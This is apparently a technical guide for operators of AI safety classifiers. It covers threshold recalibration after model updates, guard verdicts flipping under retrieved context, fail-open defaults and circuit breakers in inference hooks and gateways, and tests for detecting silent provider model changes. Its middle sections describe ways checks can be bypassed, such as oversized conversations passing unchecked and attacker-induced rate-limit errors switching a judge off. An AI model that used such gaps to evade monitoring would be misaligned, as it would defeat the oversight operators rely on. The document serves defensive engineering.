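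The share of harmful text in the traffic also affects what a score means. Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores on data that was half toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity on that data, or odds of 4 to 1. On a site where only 1% of comments are toxic, the same evidence would give odds of about 4 to 99, so about 4% of comments with that score would be toxic.

A safeguard that checks answers gets its traffic from the main model, so a new version of that model can change the traffic overnight. Few direct measurements of this seem to exist, but some of the ways it could happen are fairly easy to work out.

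New refusal wording can raise the scores of harmless answers. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a moderation flag if it discusses harmful content. Suppose 2% of answers are refusals, and the old model's short "I can't help with that" set off the safeguard 1% of the time. If the new model explains what it is refusing and why, and 20% of its refusals set off the safeguard, false alarms from refusals rise from 0.02% to 0.4% of all answers. The operator might then raise the threshold to stop complaints about them. In the worked example, raising it from 1 to 2 would lower detection from 84% to 50%.

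The scorer may not process all of a longer answer. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation did not mention. If a model's typical answer grew from 400 to 1,200 characters, Perspective would go from scoring the whole answer to scoring only the first 42%.

A new tokenizer can have the same effect without any change in the text. Some safeguards might cut the text to a fixed number of tokens, counted with the main model's tokenizer, before sending it to the scorer. If the new tokenizer produces 30% more tokens, as Claude Haiku 5.5's does, the scorer receives about 23% less text. Safeguards that count with the scorer's own tokenizer are not affected.

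*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring the effect of changing the main model. It reports tests of guard models on answers that ten older open models gave to attack prompts. Llama Guard 3's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful, ranged from 60.0 on Llama 2's answers to 91.2 on Starling's.

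F1 depends on the share of answers that are harmful, so this large difference could arise even if the guard was equally good on both models and one of them refused more of the attacks. A guard with 85% detection and 5% false alarms has an F1 of about 89 if half the answers are harmful, and about 61 if only 5% are. To find out whether a threshold still works, an operator needs the detection and false-alarm rates separately for each main model.

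### Retrieved documents and changed verdicts

Text around the answer can also matter. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (She, Peterson and colleagues, October 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the user's question. The paper tested three versions of Llama Guard and two sizes of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on 6,795 harmful questions.

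For the input check, each guard judged every question twice, once alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages. The output check used 54,179 answers from eight models. Each guard judged every answer twice, once with the plain question and once with the question plus the passages. A "flip" means that the guard's two verdicts differ.

| | Input check | Output check |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
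| Range across the five guards | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Flips from a right to a wrong verdict | 72% | 64%, in a hand-labelled sample of 150 |

Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on inputs, 24%, and about 90% of its flips were for the worse, which implies that it missed roughly 19 percentage points more of the harmful questions with the passages added. But it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on outputs, so testing a guard in one role is little help in predicting how it will perform in the other. A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips. Asking the guards to reason harder, or telling them about the added context, helped only a little.

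The study shows that a guard can change its verdict on the same answer because of harmless text next to it. If a gateway update started sending search results to the guard along with the question, an operator should expect some verdicts to change, even with the same guard and main model. The study did not test a provider update, since the guards and answers were the same in both conditions. It also does not give a false alarm rate for these results, because all the questions were harmful.

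### Recalibration

If scores shift, the remedy is to remeasure the error rates and move the threshold. This requires some preparation, because nobody can get scores from the old model once the provider has replaced it.

1. Keep a frozen set of labelled texts, harmful and harmless, taken from the application's own traffic. It should include refusals, long answers and tool outputs.
2. Score the set and save every raw score, along with the date, the names of the scoring model and the main model, and the threshold. Record a missing score as missing and not as 0.
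3. Score the set again whenever a version changes. For an alias, do it on a schedule too, since the name stays the same when the model changes.
4. Sort the harmless texts by their new scores and set the threshold at the target false alarm rate. With 6,400 harmless texts and a target of 1%, it goes just below the 64th highest score.
5. Measure detection on the harmful texts at the new threshold before putting it into use.

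Low targets require a lot of harmless text. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of harmless examples:

n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

Here p is the target false alarm rate and r is the relative error the operator will accept. For a target of 1% and an error of 25% either way (a true rate between 0.75% and 1.25%), n is 6,400. For the worked example's target of 0.13%, n is about 47,000.

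Only the highest-scoring harmless messages affect the threshold, so reviewers don't have to label every message by hand. They can take 50,000 ordinary messages, read the 2,000 with the highest scores, and remove the harmful ones. After an update, they have to check any messages that are new to the top 2,000.

Suppose the operator in the worked example skips this review and sets the threshold to flag the top 0.13% of live traffic. Since 1% of the traffic is harmful, nearly all of that top slice is harmful text. The threshold is then about 3.1, and detection falls to about 13%. Shire and Kim found a similar problem with a method that carries the threshold's rank in live traffic over to the new model. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% during the update, detection fell to between 20% and 32%. In all nine comparisons where they tried it, setting the threshold on stored harmless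 prompts brought false alarms back, on average, to within about 2% of the target.

Harmless texts' scores alone can't show whether detection has fallen, though. If an update lowers only the harmful texts' scores by 0.7, detection falls from 84% to 62%, but the harmless texts' scores and the false alarm rate stay the same. The test set can contain far fewer harmful texts than harmless ones. With 500 harmful texts, the measured detection rate is accurate to within about 3 percentage points, which is enough to notice such a drop.

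The scoring service could do part of this work for its customers. Berlin, who works at Cisco, proposes converting each release's raw scores to a fixed scale, where a threshold of 0.3 always means a 1% false alarm rate and 0.5 means 0.1%. Customers could then keep their thresholds through an update. In a test on credit card fraud data, the false alarm rates were within 2.3% of their targets down to the 0.1% level. The test used a single model, so it did not measure how well the method works across releases, and the method keeps only the false alarm rate constant. Customers with unusual traffic would still have to check their own false alarm rates.

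The frozen set also helps find the cause of a change. If its scores have moved, the scoring model has changed. If only the live traffic's scores have moved, the text from users or the main model has changed. To tell which, the operator can also store a set of prompts, send them to the old and new main models, and label and score both sets of answers. A statistical monitor can track live scores continuously, but it has its own alarm threshold. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that such a monitor raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed traffic until its threshold was reset on representative data.

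Sometimes no threshold gives acceptable rates, because the new model is worse at separating the operator's harmful and harmless texts. The operator can then stay on the old snapshot for a while, if the provider still offers it, or correct the classifier's decisions with a separate layer. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a layer that estimates whether each decision is correct under the operator's own policy. In tests, it caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed. The layer needs labelled examples too, so the frozen set would still be useful.

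## What happens when a check fails or meets something unknown

A safeguard sometimes has to block a request or let it through without knowing whether it is harmful. This can happen because the checking service is slow, returns an error or sends a reply that the safeguard cannot read. It can also happen when a check runs normally but encounters a kind of content that its developers didn't know about, or when a scorer returns a score but has the wrong threshold.

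### The cost of blocking and of allowing

The better choice depends partly on how likely an unchecked request is to be harmful. Let

- p be the share of harmful requests among those whose check failed,
- H be the cost of letting a harmful request through, and
- B be the cost of blocking a harmless one.

Blocking is cheaper on average if pH > (1 − p)B, or

H/B > (1 − p)/p.

If 1% of requests are harmful and checks fail at random, blocking is better only if H is more than 99 times B. But failures often aren't random. In the earlier example of a judge model that refused to read harmful messages, about two thirds of the messages without a verdict were harmful, so blocking would be better if H were more than half of B. If an attacker can make checks fail, p may be close to 1.

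B varies too. One blocked request is a nuisance, but blocking a whole company for an afternoon is an outage.

| Case | Cost of blocking | Cost of allowing |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A slow safeguard becomes an outage | Attackers can send text that takes long to check |
| Error status | One fault in the safeguard stops everybody's work | Everything passes until somebody fixes the fault |
| Oversized body | Long conversations cannot continue | The requests with the most text pass unchecked |
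| Unreadable reply | A change of format blocks harmless traffic | A judge's refusal lets a harmful message through |
| Unknown field or block type | New features fail until the vendor updates the safeguard | Nobody checks the text in the new place |
| Unknown event type | A whole new feature fails | A whole stage of the conversation goes unchecked |

### How inference hooks work

Anthropic's documentation for inference hooks has rules for all of these cases. A hook lets a company that uses Claude Enterprise use its own safeguard to check what employees send to claude.ai, the coding tool Claude Code and other Claude products. Anthropic released the feature as a beta on August 5, 2026, and by November Anthropic's *Inference hooks* no longer described it as a beta. In a review of the beta, *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks*, Levi (2026) noted that employees cannot bypass the check from their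 own computers because Anthropic's servers trigger it.

A check works as follows:

1. An employee sends a prompt. Anthropic holds it and sends the conversation so far to a server that the company or its security vendor runs.
2. Anthropic signs this request with a secret that it shares with the company. The signature covers the request's ID, the time and the exact bytes of the body, so the server can verify that the request came from Anthropic and that nobody has altered it.
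3. The server replies with HTTP status 200 and either `{"action": "allow"}` or `{"action": "deny"}`. It can add a reason of up to 500 characters, which the employee sees if the verdict is a denial.
4. Anthropic runs the model or rejects the prompt.

This `prompt` event happens before every model call, so when an agent reads a web page through a tool, the server can check the page before the model processes it. A newer event, `tool_call`, lets the server check the tool calls in Claude's answer before any of them runs. One verdict covers all the calls in the event.

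According to Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration*, Anthropic honors a denial even if the reason is too long or the server's reference number is malformed. But it treats any reply other than a status 200 with a readable verdict as a failure, never as a denial. Many web developers would signal a refusal with status 403. If the hook fails open, a server that did this would let through the prompts it was supposed to block. The reply `{"action": "block"}` would have the same effect.

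A mistake in the signature check can also cause this. Anthropic warns that developers who decode the secret with a URL-safe base64 decoder will usually get the wrong key. The server would then reject Anthropic's genuine requests, probably with an error status, and every prompt would go to the model unchecked.

### Timeouts and the circuit breaker

An administrator sets how long Anthropic waits for a verdict, from 1 to 10,000 milliseconds. The default is 5,000. This limit covers connecting to the server, sending the conversation and receiving the reply. If the connection attempt fails, Anthropic tries once more after 100 milliseconds, within the same time limit. It does not retry after the server has responded, even with an error.

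If there is still no verdict, Anthropic applies the company's failure setting, which is either "Block the request" (fail closed) or "Allow the request" (fail open). Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks* lists "Allow the request" as the default. Levi points out that failing closed makes the security server a single point of failure for every Claude user in the company, which may be why Anthropic chose to fail open by default.

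Repeated failures trip a circuit breaker, a mechanism that stops calls to a failing service. Anthropic no longer contacts the server and applies the failure setting to every request. Users no longer wait five seconds for checks that fail anyway, but under the default setting the company has no safeguard. After 10 minutes, Anthropic starts sending the server a test request, at most about once a minute, and resumes the checks when it gets a valid verdict. (During the beta, the test was a real user's request, which went ahead whatever the verdict.)

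If a company sends 600 requests a minute, at least 6,000 go through unchecked before the first test. Anthropic's activity log records the trip as a single entry but doesn't record the individual requests during that time or the automatic recovery. A security team therefore cannot tell from the log alone how many requests went unchecked.

A server that refuses connections leaves a better record than a slow one. Failed connections don't count toward the breaker, unlike timeouts, error statuses and invalid replies. If the server is switched off and the company's hook fails open, Anthropic keeps trying to connect, and the log has an entry for every request that went through unchecked.

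An administrator trying to fix the problem can also prolong the gap, because changing any setting after the breaker trips, such as raising the timeout, stops the automatic tests. The checks then stay off until somebody turns them back on by hand, and employees won't notice because Claude works normally. Anthropic notifies administrators when the breaker trips. The status panel is less reliable, since it shows zero failures if Anthropic cannot read the counters.

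A server that is still running has a third option besides failing open and failing closed, although Levi writes that there is none. It can set its own deadline of, say, four seconds and then choose a verdict based on what it has not finished checking. It might deny a request with an unscanned attachment and allow a short question. Anthropic treats either result as an ordinary verdict, so it does not count toward the breaker. The server has to keep its own record of these cases because Anthropic cannot tell that the check was incomplete.

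### Long conversations and body limits

Anthropic sends each conversation in full. Its beta documentation gave a limit of 10 MB. The current version allows up to 64 MiB, but in practice the amount of text the model can process keeps requests below about 10 MB.

Many web servers accept much less. The default limit is 1 MB in nginx, which often receives requests on behalf of another program, and 100 kB of JSON in Express, a framework for writing web servers. Both reject larger requests with status 413. Anthropic counts that response as a failure, so with the "Allow the request" setting, the prompt goes to the model unchecked.

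Suppose an agent's session has 100 requests, and each adds 50 kB of tool output. The 20th request contains 1,000 kB and gets through nginx, but the 21st contains 1,050 kB, just over the limit. Every later request is larger, so the last 80 requests go unchecked, along with all the tool output they add. With Express's limit, only the first two requests get checked.

Most sessions are shorter, so counting sessions understates the problem. If 95 of every 100 sessions have 10 requests and the other five have 100, only 5% of sessions reach nginx's limit, but 400 of the 1,450 requests, or 28%, go unchecked. An employee could also deliberately avoid the check by attaching a large harmless document at the start of a session.

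Anthropic's connection test would not reveal the problem, because it sends a synthetic prompt that is presumably short. The settings page can show errors such as "HTTP 413 · 1.3 MB", but it keeps only the 10 most recent failures and clears them an hour after the last one. The 413 errors also count toward the circuit breaker, so enough long sessions could stop the checks on short ones too. The recovery test sends the same synthetic prompt, so the server would then pass it and the cycle could start again.

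The operator can raise the limit to 64 MiB, both in nginx and in the program behind it, but the check may then take too long. If the scanner processes 1 MB per second, a 5 MB conversation takes the full five seconds allowed, and the request fails with a timeout instead of a 413 error.

A faster server would check only the new messages and reuse its decisions on the old ones. It has to store denials as well as approvals, because a message that the hook blocks on claude.ai stays in the conversation, and the app sends it again with the next message. If the server checked only the newest message, it would deny a prompt with a card number but then let the number through when the employee sent a harmless follow-up. Storing the denial lets the server keep blocking the conversation until the employee edits the blocked message or starts a new chat.

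### The rule for unknown blocks and events

Anthropic expects to extend the protocol, and tells developers what their servers should do with anything they don't recognize:

| New element | Required response |
|---|---|
| A field, or the name of a Claude application | Ignore it |
| A type of content block | Do not reject the request because of it |
| A type of event | Answer "allow" |

A server can skip a field it doesn't recognize, but it still has to return a verdict on an unknown event. Anthropic says to return "allow" because an error response counts as a failure, and repeated failures trip the circuit breaker. Prompts and tool calls share one breaker, so errors on a new event could stop the checks on ordinary prompts. With "Block the request" set, they could block everyone in the company from using Claude.

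A denial would not trip the breaker. But if servers denied every event they didn't recognize, each outdated server would block the new feature for its whole company, and Anthropic would have to wait for every vendor to update before releasing anything.

During the beta, `prompt` was the only event, so a server from that time that follows the rule will approve every `tool_call` event without inspecting it. The setting "Validate tool calls" is on by default in new configurations. A company that connects such a server today would therefore have tool-call checks that are switched on but never block anything.

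Suppose Claude is about to email a card number to a stranger. Anthropic sends the tool call to the old server, which returns "allow", and the email goes out. The next `prompt` event includes the same tool call in the conversation, where the old server can read it. The server then denies the request, but the email has already been sent.

The company is no worse off than before Anthropic introduced the event, when no server could check a tool call in advance. But its administrators may now believe that tool calls are checked in advance. An unknown block type can be worse, because Anthropic might move text into it that the server used to check.

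There are several ways to reduce this cost:

- The server can answer "allow" and raise an alarm the first time it meets a new type. This takes a few lines of code and follows Anthropic's rule. The new content still goes unchecked until the developers respond, but at least they know about it.
- It can search every string in an unknown block. Anthropic permits this, and the server may deny the request if it finds something forbidden. The method works well for card numbers and passwords, and less well for a classifier that needs to know what the text is for.
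- It can run its usual checks on any event that contains a list of messages. A `tool_call` event has the same main fields as a `prompt` event, so a server written this way would have checked tool calls from the first day. However, denying an unknown event goes against Anthropic's instructions, and a future event might handle a denial differently.
- It can deny unknown types for a few employees, such as those who handle classified documents. This also breaks the rule, and those employees would lose new features until the vendor updates the server.

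Using the first two together seems best for most companies, because they catch the most recognizable secrets without blocking new features. The last makes sense only when H is so much larger than B that losing a feature for a few weeks hardly matters.

### Defaults in gateway safeguards

Safeguards that run in a gateway have failure settings too, and the defaults differ even within LiteLLM. The table draws on LiteLLM's pages for four products, *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, *Straiker*, *PANW Prisma AIRS* and *Vigil Guard*, and on setup instructions from Fiddler, another safeguard vendor.

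| Safeguard | Default if the check fails | Details |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's general interface | Block | Applies to any error, including an unreadable reply |
| Gray Swan Cygnal | Allow | Applies also to a reply without a usable score |
| Straiker | Block | Retries up to twice first |
| Prisma AIRS | Block | Configuration errors always block |
| Vigil Guard | Block | Operators can choose to allow if the service is unreachable |
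| Fiddler | Block if unreachable, allow if an internal check fails | Two separate settings |

An operator who replaces Straiker with Cygnal and keeps the defaults therefore switches from failing closed to failing open. LiteLLM accepts only a number from 0 to 1 as a Cygnal score and treats a missing score as a failed check. But with the default setting, the request still goes through, and the failure appears only in the log.

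Fiddler's two settings are easy to confuse. One applies when LiteLLM cannot reach Fiddler, and the other applies when LiteLLM reaches Fiddler but one of Fiddler's detectors times out. If an operator sets only `unreachable_fallback: fail_closed`, unchecked requests can still pass, because Fiddler allows a request by default when a detector times out.

Inference hooks can have the same two layers. TrueFoundry's *Anthropic Inference Hooks* describes a server that passes Anthropic's requests to the safeguards in TrueFoundry's gateway. If a server like this returns "allow" because a safeguard behind it has failed, "Block the request" has no effect, since Anthropic has received a valid verdict.

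LiteLLM recommends that Straiker fail closed before the model call and fail open after it. During a Straiker outage, the first check blocks new requests before they reach the model, so the answers that go unchecked are mainly those to requests already under way. This combination is reasonable, except for agents whose answers contain tool calls that can't be undone.

Retries also work differently. Anthropic retries a check only if it could not connect. If an operator turns on retries, LiteLLM's general interface resends a check that timed out or lost its connection after it was sent, but not one that never connected. Each retry gets the full timeout again, so with a 5-second timeout and one retry, a user may wait 10 seconds.

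Gateways also have size limits. Straiker's default is 524,288 bytes, while Anthropic's API accepts requests of up to 128 MB, more than 200 times as much.

According to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, the gateway returns an error by default when a safeguard cannot read an attachment, but the operator can choose to let such attachments through. Inference hooks leave this choice to the company's server. Anthropic never sends the server the image itself, so a screenshot of a customer list arrives as an attachment with no text. The server can deny all such attachments, but then employees cannot show Claude any images.

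### When an error code changes

Some safeguards block on certain errors and allow on others, so their behavior depends on which error code the provider returns for each problem. Until September 2, 2026, many OpenAI endpoints returned status 503 both when a customer's traffic rose too quickly and when a model was overloaded. OpenAI now returns 429 for the rise in traffic and still returns 503 for the overload.

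OpenAI's *Error codes* notes that its Python library raises a different exception for each status, `RateLimitError` for 429 and `InternalServerError` for 503. Suppose a safeguard uses a judge model at OpenAI, and the company's traffic suddenly doubles. The result depends on how the developer handled errors:

| Error handling | Before the change (503) | After the change (429) |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard passes the status on to LiteLLM, where `unreachable_fallback` is `fail_open` | Allow | Block |
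| The code blocks on `InternalServerError` and allows on `RateLimitError` | Block | Allow |
| The code handles only `InternalServerError` | As the developer intended | The check crashes |

In the first row, LiteLLM treats 502, 503 and 504 errors as signs that the safeguard is unreachable and lets the request through. It treats a 429 as an ordinary error and blocks the request by default. Customers would start to see errors during busy periods, and somebody would look into it.

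The second row is more dangerous. The developer may have reasoned that a 503 means the judge is down, while a 429 is a brief problem with the company's own quota that users should not suffer for. After the change, a sudden rise in traffic turns the safeguard off.

An attacker could cause this deliberately. OpenAI advises customers who send more than 1 million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At 500 tokens per check, that is 2,000 checks per minute. An attacker who quickly added more than 1,000 messages per minute to that traffic might trigger the 429 errors, even if the company was within its normal rate limits, and could then send the harmful message among the others.

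Some 429 errors also last much longer than a traffic spike. OpenAI returns the same status when a customer runs out of credit or reaches a spending limit, including the monthly limits it introduced in July. If a project reaches its limit on the 20th, a safeguard that allows requests after a 429 could approve everything for the rest of the month. NeuralTrust's TrustGuard has a similar problem when its `fail_open` setting is on. According to NeuralTrust, the setting applies to every status other than 200, including 401, which usually means the key is invalid. An expired key would therefore disable the safeguard until somebody noticed the warnings.

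OpenAI announced its change and advises developers to check the more specific `error.code` as well as the status. The code helps developers decide whether to retry and whom to alert. The decision to block or allow a request is safer if it depends only on whether the safeguard has a verdict and on what the request could do. A new or renumbered error then leads to the same decision as the old one.

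Retries still have to fit within the caller's time limit. OpenAI's errors can include a `Retry-After` header with the minimum number of seconds to wait, which is 56 in its documentation's example. A judge behind an inference hook has five seconds to respond by default, so its server should stop retrying early enough to send its own verdict before Anthropic applies the failure setting.

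## Detecting that a provider has changed a model

People can't retest a judge's prompt or move a threshold in response to a model change unless they know about the change. Providers announce new models prominently but are less reliable about announcing changes to existing ones. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that eight of nine providers keep a public changelog, but only two flag safety-relevant behavior changes in it. None of the nine gives customers a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one its safety report describes.

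A provider can change a model without changing its name, even when it announces the change. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after releasing them, and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. A safeguard that used either model to judge screenshots could have reached different verdicts before and after the fix, even though it used the same model name in its requests.

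If a provider doesn't announce a change, customers can detect it only from the model's answers. These vary even when the model stays the same, because models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so one unusual answer is weak evidence of a change.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changes in a provider's models, showed how much can change in three months. It compared two versions that OpenAI offered under separate dates, so it does not show a secret update.

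Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 easy programming problems, asked for "the code only", and submitted its output directly to an online judge that runs and tests programs. The share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version added three backquotes, used for formatting, before and after the code, which made it invalid as a program. When they removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed. GPT-4 had improved at these problems, but software that ran its output directly would have stopped working.

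A safeguard's parser could have failed in the same way. When told to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets but capitalized the first letter. Updates can also fix parser failures. GPT-4's share of exactly correct answers in a question-answering agent built with the LangChain library rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one of the March failures, the model had found the right answer but LangChain could not parse it.

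The choice of test questions can hide a change or exaggerate it. On a test set that was half primes and half composites, GPT-4's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 84% to 51% because the June version called nearly every number composite. On a test set of only composite numbers, the same update would have looked like an improvement.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers vary without an update. GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27% of opinion survey questions between its March and June versions. Two runs of the same version disagreed on only 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June, so the update changed far more answers than random variation would explain.

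### How a two-sample test works

A two-sample test is a systematic way to check whether a provider has changed a model. The operator collects answers to the same prompts at two different times and calculates whether the two sets of answers differ more than they would if the model had not changed.

For a small example, take a model that answers a prompt with "cat", "cat" and "car" in March, and with "cot", "cot" and "dot" in April. Let the similarity of two answers be the number of positions where they have the same letter. Two March answers have a similarity of 2.33 on average, and so do two April answers, but a March answer and an April answer have only 1.33. The test statistic is

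D = (average within March) + (average within April) − 2 × (average between them) = 2.33 + 2.33 − 2 × 1.33 = 2.

If the model had not changed, D would be close to 0 on average. A permutation test checks whether 2 is unusually large by calculating D for every possible way of dividing the six answers into two groups of three. There are ten ways, and all except the real one give a D of about −0.2. So a result this large would come up one time in ten even if the model had not changed. This probability is called the p-value.

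A p-value of one in ten is weak evidence, but it is the smallest possible with three answers on each side. With four on each side, there are 35 ways to divide the answers into two equal groups, so the smallest possible p-value is about 3%.

The operator raises an alarm when the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%. This level is also the false alarm rate. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a given kind of real change.

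### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a statistic of this form, called the maximum mean discrepancy, and compares each answer only with answers to the same prompt. In the paper's experiments, models continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia text for up to 50 tokens. The test used 250 answers from each side, an average of ten per prompt.

Researchers tried to detect two changes a provider might make without telling anyone. One is quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to save money. The other is watermarking, which slightly raises the probability of certain tokens so that somebody can later recognize the model's text. At a 5% false alarm rate, their test had a median power of 77.4% against these changes. It nearly always detected a swap for a different model, except between some members of the Llama family, where its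 power was about 75%.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a company's service for one model, at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the original models for comparison. Eleven endpoints gave significantly different answers from the originals. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. No audit cost more than $0.93.

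Customers of a closed model don't have its weights, so they have to compare its current answers with answers saved earlier. This can show whether the endpoint has changed since then, but not whether it was serving the advertised model in the first place. Customers also can't use tests that need a locally run copy of the reference model and its token probabilities, such as the rank-based uniformity test, which *DiFR* (2025) compares with Gao and colleagues' method.

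### Log probabilities of a single token

Audits that use whole answers are cheap only if they are infrequent. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending the 25 prompts to one endpoint every hour costs $146 a year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduces this to $0.14 by getting more information from each request. The method sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output and the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

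The log probabilities fluctuate even between identical requests, because a provider processes each request alongside other customers' requests and on varying hardware. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over the old requests and over the new ones. The statistic is the mean absolute difference between these averages:

S = (1/n) × Σ |old average − new average|, summed over the n tokens.

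For example, if "Hello" moves from −0.5 to −0.8 and "Hi" from −1.2 to −0.9, S is 0.3. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because most ways of modifying a model, such as fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples), change nearly all of its weights, which slightly shifts the probabilities after almost any prompt.

Chauvin and colleagues tested detection methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They measured how well each method separated changed models from unchanged ones using AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking scored 0.92 with ten requests to the original model and ten to the altered one. Gao and colleagues' test scored only 0.67, since many of the alterations were much subtler than quantization. Asking 100 algebra questions scored 0.88, but doing so every hour would cost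 $332 a year. None of the methods was good at detecting small amounts of LoRA fine-tuning, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

They also sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints at 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The following table groups their results:

| Providers | Endpoints | Endpoint-years of monitoring | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
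|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI and Microsoft's Azure | 18 | 4.4 | 3 | 0.7 |
| The other seven | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models. Still, someone who picks an open-weight model so that it will stay the same may find that it changes if another company hosts it. The OpenAI result of zero changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is encouraging, but it is still compatible with one change per endpoint every two or three years.

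The 37 changes are only suspected, because there was no independent record to check them against. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if S exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they probably missed many small ones. At least one of the changes they counted may have been superficial. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a minor tokenizer change.

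In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about changes they had suspected earlier. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for detecting model changes that needs only the text of the answer and control over the temperature. It was designed to work without log probabilities because only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned them.

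B3IT uses border inputs, which are prompts after which the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by δ, the odds between them at temperature T are e^(δ/T) to 1, so an exact tie gives even odds. If an update opens a gap of 0.05, the odds at a temperature of 1 become 1.05 to 1, and it would take many thousands of answers to notice the change. At a temperature of 0.01, they become about 148 to 1, so the second token rarely appears. With an ordinary prompt, one token is clearly ahead, so at a low temperature the model will give the same answer before and after a small update.

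Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and hardware noise make some near-ties behave like ties. To find them, B3IT sends very short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps any that produce different answers as border inputs. It then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs. A later test requests three new answers to each, 15 in all.

With a single border input, this would raise too many false alarms, because an unchanged model gives three identical answers one time in four, like three tosses of a coin. The chance that this happens with all five border inputs is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. B3IT uses a less strict rule. It measures how far the new answer frequencies are from the old ones, averages this distance over the five inputs, and compares the average with a threshold.

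On an expanded version of the same benchmark, B3IT had an AUROC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly tests. The best of the other text-only methods had an AUROC of 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models and 34 providers. They tried up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint and found at least one border input on 76% of the endpoints. This rose to 78% when they also paid for reasoning tokens on models that would not answer without reasoning. Two endpoints were unusable because the API hid the model's reasoning, which included the first token it generated.

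A separate, earlier run monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog directly confirms one of them. On January 29, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model. Two more changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may be related to a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model. Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint-year, almost three times the rate in the log-probability study. But the endpoints were different and mostly cheap, and the period was short.

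### Random choices as a fingerprint

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourth method, which needs neither log probabilities nor a low temperature. It is designed to check relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. When asked to pick a random number, letter or color, a language model usually gives some answers more often than others, and these common answers differ from model to model. Miao and colleagues collect 1,000 answers to each of five such prompts from a trusted endpoint, and later 50 answers to each from the endpoint they want to check.

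A chi-squared test compares the two sets of answers for each prompt. It adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over all the counts, where the expected counts are calculated as if both endpoints gave each answer at the same rate. If the trusted endpoint returned blue 700 times and green 300 times, and the relay returned each 25 times, the sum is 8.9 and the p-value is about 0.003.

The method then combines the five p-values with the formula

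T = average of tan(π(½ − p)), combined p-value = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

The tangent becomes very large when p is close to 0, so one revealing prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones. If the other four p-values are all 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.014, low enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ordered pairs of 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four claimed models they examined in detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. This figure is a poor measure of false alarms, because 15 of every 16 cases were swaps. A test that caught every swap but wrongly flagged 5% of honest endpoints would still be correct 99.7% of the time. An audit cost $0.003 to $0.048, depending on the model, and collecting the trusted answers cost $0.06 to $0.96.

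An operator could use the method on a provider by treating the provider's earlier answers as the trusted ones. Daily tests would cost about $1 to $18 a year. However, the study tested swaps between complete models, so it's unclear how well the method would detect a small update to the same model.

The test is also sensitive to settings. Adding a neutral system prompt or slightly changing the sampling sometimes triggered frequent false alarms for GPT-6 Sol and two other models. If a gateway inserts a sentence into every request, an update to the gateway could look like an update to the model. Running the test both through the gateway and directly would distinguish the two.

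| Method | Needs | Requests per test | Measured performance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
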